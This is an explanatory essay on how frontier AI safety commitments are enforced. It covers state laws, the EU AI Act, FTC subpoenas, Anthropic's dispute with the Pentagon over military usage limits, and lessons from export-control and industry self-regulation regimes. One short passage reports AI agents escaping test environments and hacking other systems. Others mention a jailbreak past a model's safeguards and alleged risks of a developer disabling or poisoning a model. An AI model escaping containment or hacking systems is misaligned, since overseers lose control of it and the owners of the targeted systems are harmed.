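Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the White House accord, companies promise to have an outside auditor sooner, but they face no fine for breaking that promise.

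State AI laws have an uncertain future. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and Congress could override them with a federal law.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act binds companies either way. Signing mainly gives them a simpler way to show that they comply.

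The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power on 2 August to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over a model during testing, when its developer knows least about it.

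### Broken promises as deception

The FTC also enforces consumer protection law, so it can act against a broken promise even without a law specific to AI. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the agency's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material (likely to affect what they buy or do).

If a company tells customers that it tests every new model for leaks of personal data and then skips the test, its claim is false, and customers would probably care. In 2014 the FTC used this reasoning against Snapchat, which had told users that their messages disappeared even though there were easy ways to save them.

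Promises about catastrophic risk fit the test less well. The agency would have to show that a subscriber chose a chatbot partly because of, say, its developer's policy on biological weapons. This might be easier with Anthropic than with its rivals, because Anthropic has made safety part of its brand. A company that openly revises a promise is also in a better legal position than one that secretly breaks it, since customers can't reasonably rely on a policy after the company has withdrawn it.

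The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Subpoenas can bring out internal records that no rating or academic study could use, but they don't show that either company broke the law.

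The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally gets an order that bans the practice, and fines follow if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012.

### What authorities can enforce now

In early December 2026, the main duties stood as follows:

| Duty | Who can enforce it | When |
|---|---|---|
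| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California | Now |
| Publish a safety report by the time of release | California | Now |
| Report critical incidents | California and the EU; New York | Now; from January 2027 |
| Assess and reduce serious risks | EU | Now |
| Avoid deceiving customers about safety | FTC | Now |
| Undergo an annual independent audit | Illinois | From 2028 |
| Meet the White House accord's deadlines | Nobody | – |

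Most of the American duties require companies to disclose what they do. A regulator can punish a company for breaking its own release rule, but California doesn't set a level of danger at which every developer must withhold a model. Of the authorities in the table, only the European Commission has clear power to keep an unsafe model off its market.

The penalties differ just as much. Suppose a company could earn an extra €200 million by cutting four weeks of testing. A $1 million fine in California would be too small to deter it. If the company had a turnover of €50 billion, an EU fine could reach €1.5 billion, and even a 14% chance of paying that would make the expected fine larger than the gain. The Commission has had the power to impose such fines for only four months, so companies don't yet know how likely it is to use it.

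## Military customers and company limits on use

Regulators can fine a developer that drops its safeguards, but governments are also customers, and a military customer may want fewer safeguards. OpenAI and Google have dropped pledges that limited their military work. Anthropic kept two narrow limits in 2026, and the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier.

### OpenAI and Google

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then dropped the general ban on military work and adopted a broader rule against harming people, which still gave developing or using weapons as an example of forbidden conduct. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security projects such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in "warfighting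 and enterprise domains". There is no public evidence that the Pentagon asked for the policy change, but the old policy would have ruled out much of this work.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let its contract lapse and promised not to build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, such as the data company Palantir.

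On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the pledge, along with one against surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law, but neither rules out weapons. The old pledge had lasted more than six years, though for most of that time the military had little use for general-purpose models. By December 2025 the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini to its staff on a new platform, GenAI.mil.

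### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was already deeply involved in military work. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

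In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead of its own restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. In his strategy, as quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, he called for models "free from usage policy constraints" and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Companies in a race to the bottom reason in much the same way, but here the argument came from the buyer, which was also writing its demands into contracts.

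Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each:

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** Officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent mass surveillance.
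- **Fully autonomous weapons.** These select and attack targets without a human. Amodei accepted that they might eventually be vital for defence, but said current models were not reliable enough. He offered to work with the department on reliability, and says it didn't accept.

Anthropic couldn't enforce either limit. It couldn't see what military users asked Claude, and it couldn't change or switch off a model it had delivered. If the department had signed and then broken its promise, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak.

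### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, cutting it off from military business, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

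Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He issued the formal designation on 3 March.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

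### Who took the work

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified network within hours of the ban. The contract language it published allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier.

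OpenAI's weapons clause resembles Anthropic's, but it depends on rules that the department partly writes. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and a future secretary could relax it. Anthropic wanted a limit that would survive such a change. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. Anthropic published his apology for it in March.

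Anthropic's rivals gave it some support but did not turn down the military work. Sam Altman said Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Microsoft, an Anthropic investor, filed a brief supporting the company in the California case. In the appeals case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed one of the 15 in a personal capacity, and technology trade associations filed another. No rival frontier developer filed one in its own name.

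### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and they ended differently:

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
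| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, violating the First Amendment. The department had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here," which didn't suggest much fear of sabotage. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but she accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

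Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the appeals court's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't stay on an old version forever. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

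Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so this definition could cover almost any of them. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, also criticises the uncertainty for contractors. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's words suggest it had other threats in mind.

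Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the wider bans are blocked.

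### Who should set military limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can't remove a software company's chief executive as they can a president, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work when it is needed. No army would want to call a company for permission during an attack. Michael's best example was a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

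Thayer (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a vital system while keeping control over lawful uses of it. He also wrote the only brief supporting the government on appeal.

Anthropic agreed that the military makes operational decisions. It said its limits covered two broad kinds of use, which it had disclosed in advance, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy a product that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

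That is a good answer to the designation, since elected leaders' authority over the armed forces doesn't oblige every company to sell them whatever they want. But it is a weaker answer to the worry about dependence, because an army that has built its planning around one model can't replace it quickly.

A Pentagon spokesman quoted by the German broadcaster DW also said the military had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have ruled out little that the military wanted to do. The department was defending the principle that suppliers don't set limits, while Anthropic wanted protection in case the law or the policy changed.

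An essay in Small Wars Journal calls Anthropic's virtue "selective" because the company predicts severe job losses from AI while selling it as fast as it can. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's moral authority, but it is irrelevant to whether Claude can reliably choose targets.

Congress could settle much of this by legislating on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A law binding the military would apply no matter which supplier it used, and elected representatives would have made the decision. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule came from a department memorandum, so his appeal to democratic authority would be stronger if Congress had voted on the rule.

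### Switching and punishment

A buyer needs only one willing supplier. In 2025, the Pentagon gave similar contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If each developer had a 70% chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others, the chance that all four would refuse would be 0.7⁴, or 24%, leaving a 76% chance that at least one would agree. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company considered unsafe, but it couldn't keep the military from using another model for them.

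A compact could keep the military from switching suppliers if every capable supplier adopted the same limit. The White House accord doesn't list military uses that its signatories must refuse. A joint refusal would also be legally risky. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against a boycott by lawyers who refused to defend poor clients until the local government raised their fees. AI companies could argue that they weren't asking for more money, but they would still be competitors agreeing not to serve a customer. Even if all of them refused, the military could download an open-weight model if one were good enough for the job.

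Even a limit shared by every supplier could fail if the government can punish companies for refusing to drop it. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million. If "multiple billions" means $3 billion, the threatened loss was 15 times as large, so a company willing to lose the contract on principle might still give in. Firms in the repeated game keep an agreement because breaking it eventually costs them money, but here the government threatened a company with losses for keeping its promise.

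The government's power to punish a developer is limited, though. The California court blocked the broadest measures within a month, and Anthropic's valuation rose during the dispute. The government also still wanted the company's technology. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. A developer has some bargaining power if the government can't easily replace its model, but it loses that power once a rival catches up.

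### Restricting exports while removing limits at home

The United States restricts chip sales to China partly to keep frontier AI out of Chinese weapons. It also punished an American company for refusing to let its model run autonomous weapons. Both actions are consistent with seeking military advantage, but they conflict if export controls are meant to give American developers time to be careful.

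In his February statement, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had supported chip controls and cut off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party at its own expense. The government welcomed these restrictions on foreign customers but objected to restrictions on its own use. In June, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic after researchers found a way past a model's safeguards. Within four months, Anthropic had been in trouble first for imposing too many limits and then because its limits were too weak. In both cases officials wanted to make the final decision, which makes it hard for a developer to know how much caution it can safely promise.

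If Chinese commanders expect American forces to use AI without suppliers' limits, they have more reason to demand unrestricted models from their own developers. A Chinese company that refused would have little hope of stopping its government in court.

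## What earlier arrangements among states and industries show

The White House accord is about ten weeks old and the chip controls are four years old, so neither has been tested for long. Some arrangements among exporting countries or competing companies have run for decades. In all of them a participant could gain by cheating, but they differed in who checked for compliance and what a cheater stood to lose.

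### CoCom

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. NATO relied on better technology to offset larger Soviet forces, so it wanted to keep advanced computers and machine tools, as well as weapons, from the Soviets.

CoCom was an informal arrangement. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, its members probably never had a written agreement. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of embargoed goods and, once a week, to consider requests for exceptions. Any member could block a request. But each government policed its own exporters, and CoCom had no power to punish a member that ignored its decisions.

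Each country was tempted to sell what the others withheld, because it would then have the Soviet market to itself. At first American aid outweighed this temptation. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's entire trade with the East. In 1951 the United States passed a law threatening to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, though no president ever did so. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2 billion and trade with the East had grown to about $2.5 billion.

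The embargo list also shrank, from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, partly because the Korean War had ended. Members later made more exceptions, whose value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. About half the requests for exceptions came from the United States, which argued for the strictest embargo but also made the computers that Soviet buyers most wanted.

CoCom nevertheless lasted almost 40 years after the large aid payments ended. A declassified CIA paper notes that the unanimity rule strengthened it when the allies agreed and weakened it when their trade and security interests diverged. Fear of the Soviet Union kept those interests fairly close.

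### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The best-known breach involved machines for cutting very smooth propellers, which make submarines quieter and harder to track. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for $17.4 million in 1981 and four more for $10.7 million in 1983. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied computer controls. The first four machines were two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes each. They could move a tool along nine axes at once, but Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that they could use only two, which made the sale look legal.

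The Pentagon made the affair public in March 1987, about three years after the last machines left Japan. By one account, an employee of a trading company involved in the deal had tried to blackmail his colleagues and then gone to CoCom. By another, American officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine only $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The Japanese government imposed a much heavier penalty by banning the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of $100 million or more in sales. If those sales were as profitable per dollar as the $28 million Soviet deals, cheating would still have been profitable on average whenever the chance of discovery was below 28%.

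The parent company had more to fear from Washington, where the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports of Toshiba products. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987) reports that American companies that would have lost money lobbied against the ban. Congress eventually settled for milder sanctions. Japan meanwhile toughened its export law and doubled the number of its investigators.

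Estimates of the sale's damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after it. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. CoCom made restricted goods harder and more expensive for Soviet buyers to get, but it failed to stop many sales, even of machines the size of a house.

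### Wassenaar and the satellite rules

The allies disbanded CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Cupitt and Grillot point out in *COCOM is Dead, Long Live COCOM* that the members kept their existing controls, although many observers had expected cooperation to fade. In December 1995 the former members agreed to replace CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, including Russia.

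Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a common list of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides alone whether to license a sale. Members tell one another about certain sales they have refused, but another member can make the same sale without penalty. Changes to the list need every member's agreement, so Russia can block additions aimed at itself.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor tool for holding back a particular rival. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that the American AI chip controls developed outside it, which is why the United States had to negotiate separately with the Dutch and the Japanese over chipmaking equipment. Wassenaar also exempts software that is "generally available to the public", which seems to include published open-weight models.

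In 1999 the United States adopted stricter controls on satellite exports than its allies had. American satellite makers had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites from the dual-use list to the munitions list. Manufacturers then needed State Department licences for many routine dealings with friendly countries. A European competitor, now called Thales Alenia Space, started selling satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them.

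American manufacturers blamed the rules for their falling share of the world market. They clearly lost some orders because of the rules, but the number is disputed. Demand slumped after the telecoms boom ended in 2000, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. The market is also tiny. If operators order 20 large satellites in a year, three customers changing their minds can move a country's share by 15 percentage points. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the dual-use list in 2014 but kept its ban on sending them to China.

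CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* concludes from the history of satellite export controls that such controls can delay a determined rival but not keep it out permanently. They work best when a few places dominate the supply, as is true of advanced chips today, and much less well once the technology becomes common. The "American-free" satellite suggests that customers will look for other suppliers when controls make one unreliable, although Thales dropped the product in 2013 after learning that some of its parts were controlled after all.

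### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the main trade association had to accept ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

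The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company could therefore join, skip the expensive improvements and still benefit from the programme's good reputation.

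King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used the emissions reports that federal law requires, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. To compare different chemicals, they divided the pounds of each one released by its "reportable quantity", the size of spill that calls for emergency action. A pound of the most toxic chemicals counts as 1, while a pound of isopropyl alcohol, with a limit of 5,000 pounds, counts as 0.0002. Adding these up gives a facility's total, E. They then estimated the emissions E* that would be normal for a facility of that size, in that sector and year:

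relative emissions = E − E*.

A positive score means a plant is dirty for its type. The comparison matters because members tended to be large companies in dirty parts of the industry, so raw totals would have made them look bad however well they ran their plants.

Members were dirtier even after this adjustment, and they didn't improve any faster than non-members. In the simpler calculations they improved more slowly, but that difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That method relies mostly on firms that joined or left the programme, and few did. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it. Both members and non-members got cleaner over the period, and the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

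Companies that polluted more may have been more eager to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants, and found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable ones. In other work, they found that members had fewer accidents. Both results make sense if companies take more care when they would suffer the harm themselves. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

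From 2005 the association required outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no clear average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. One likely reason is that the certifiers examined management systems and didn't set limits on pollution. Auditors under the White House accord will similarly check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

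### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities did much better. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. A utility that neglected maintenance could save money in the short run, but other utilities would share the blame for any accident.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then covered 26 utilities with 66 sites. Every two years, a team of about 20 people, some borrowed from other utilities, spent two weeks inspecting each site and several more weeks preparing for the inspection and writing it up. Each site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president read out all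 the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose site had a 4 had to explain why immediately.

Besides embarrassment, INPO could rely on pressure from the utilities' mutual insurer and the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The insurer charged less for plants with top grades and would probably have withdrawn cover from a utility that left INPO. The NRC could close a plant. In the mid-1980s INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job, and found the owner's response inadequate. The NRC ordered a shutdown, INPO attacked the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

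Federal law also gives the utilities a reason to watch one another. If an accident causes more damage than a plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact".

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over INPO's first three decades, though the regulator had tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and deserves some of the credit. Operators also had a financial reason to run their plants safely, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. INPO has had failures too. Greenpeace points to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where in 2002 workers found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

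INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak openly, but this leaves the public less informed. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that the regulator still did its own inspections, but in about 12 cases over two years did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors had joined its programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, partly because the industry polices itself so well. If self-policing works well because a strong regulator backs it, cutting inspections for that reason could weaken both.

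### Companies that make DNA to order

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a few of the sequences customers could order would help them build a dangerous virus. Careful companies compare each order with a database of known threats. If they find a match, they investigate the customer before deciding whether to fill the order. Screening costs money and delays some orders, and a customer who doesn't want to answer questions can try another supplier.

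In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure. They estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, and the consortium still gave that figure in 2022. That year, EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* cautioned that nobody knew how much DNA companies screened, and that a meaningful amount probably shipped with little or no screening.

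In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack complains that DNA manufacturers that don't screen orders may win business from those that do. He runs a manufacturer that screens, so he would benefit from a rule that put the same costs on his competitors. Even so, AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* observes that the American companies with the best safety practices also have the largest market shares. Good screening software is free, so companies save fairly little by skipping the checks. Large pharmaceutical customers may also prefer a supplier with a clean reputation.

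Even willing companies can miss dangerous orders. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers by ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped them. A buyer can also split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, so that no single company sees enough to worry about.

A bill before Congress would make screening compulsory. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), it would cover companies that sell DNA or the machines for making it, and would require them to look for split orders without exposing customers' private data. Many manufacturers support compulsory screening. They have maintained a voluntary standard for 17 years but don't trust it to bind companies that never signed it.

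### What separates the arrangements that held

The table compares the five longest-running arrangements on the features that might explain their results:

| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Responsible Care | INPO | Gene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 17 at the end | 42 | 130 to 160 in the 2000 study | 26 in 2011 | 5 at the start |
| **Can others see a breach?** | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, in federal data | Yes, through inspections | Rarely |
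| **Shared cost of failure** | Soviet military strength | Weak | Reputation | Reputation and money | Reputation |
| **Outside penalty** | American pressure | None | None for breaking the codes | Regulator can close a plant | None yet for skipping screening in the US |
| **Something members need** | American aid, then technology | Nothing | Nothing | Insurance | Nothing |
| **Result** | Lasted 44 years but leaked | List survives, members sell as they choose | Members improved no faster | No utility has left | Large firms screen, gaps remain |

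Small groups can reach agreement more easily. Five DNA companies were able to agree on a procedure that covered most of the market. But CoCom was smaller than INPO and leaked far more, so a small group still needs a way to detect violations. It also needs to include the companies that matter, since a customer refused by a member of the DNA consortium can buy elsewhere.

Making breaches visible helps only if somebody acts on them. The government published the chemical companies' emissions, and two professors could work out which plants were dirtier than others of their type, yet members still improved no faster than non-members. INPO hides its grades from the public but gets results because the insurer and the other chief executives see them. The Toshiba case did bring a heavy penalty, but it came years too late to stop the sale.

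The chemical and nuclear industries each organised themselves after a disaster that damaged the whole industry's reputation. A shared reputation wasn't enough to stop chemical companies from polluting, because a firm that kept polluting saved the whole cost of cleaning up and faced only a small part of the public's anger. Nuclear utilities could also be billed for one another's accidents. This doesn't make a careless owner much more careful, since that owner would pay only a small share of the pool, but it gives the other owners a reason to send inspectors.

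Outside penalties and control over something members need seem to matter most. INPO has both, while Responsible Care had neither. CoCom was strictest when the United States was paying for Europe's recovery, and Japan toughened its law when Toshiba risked losing American customers. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, says that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often add independent checks. Later studies of certification suggest that independent checks achieve little without that outside pressure.

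These are only a few cases, and INPO has almost every advantage, so nobody can tell from its record which ones it needs.

### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than any of these industries. INPO inspects a plant every two years, and a developer that releases a major model every six months would produce four between inspections. INPO also needed almost nine years to build the authority it showed at Peach Bottom, and Toshiba's deception stayed secret for longer than most AI models stay in use.

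The number of rivals looks more encouraging, at least inside the United States, because six companies signed the White House accord, compared with the 26 utilities in INPO. But those utilities were mostly local monopolies when they founded it. A household in Pennsylvania couldn't switch to a power company in Georgia that spent less on safety, and a utility lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor well. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They also have Chinese competitors outside the accord, whereas no foreign power company could take an American utility's business.

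Much of AI is also intangible, and a model's weights are far easier to smuggle than the 220-tonne machines that CoCom's officials failed to stop. The history of export controls therefore supports controlling chips more than controlling models.

The potential rewards are also larger in AI. Toshiba Machine broke the law for $28 million in sales. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November 2026, and governments also hope for military superiority. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that self-regulation isn't enough when the rewards for harmful behaviour exceed the social penalties, and they expect this to be true of AI. They also find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a discouraging precedent for an agreement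 between the United States and China, though with so few such technologies, it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

AI developers do depend on others for advanced chips. They need them about as badly as a nuclear utility needs insurance, and a few companies make them. The oil-spill commission suggested that the government could require companies to join a safety institute before drilling offshore. Congress could similarly require developers to pass independent audits before buying large numbers of advanced chips, which would give a compact among American companies the outside penalty it now lacks. Nvidia is unlikely to impose such a condition by itself, because it earns money from every chip it sells. The condition would also have to cover chips that developers design for themselves, as Google does, or the biggest companies could avoid it the way satellite buyers avoided American parts.
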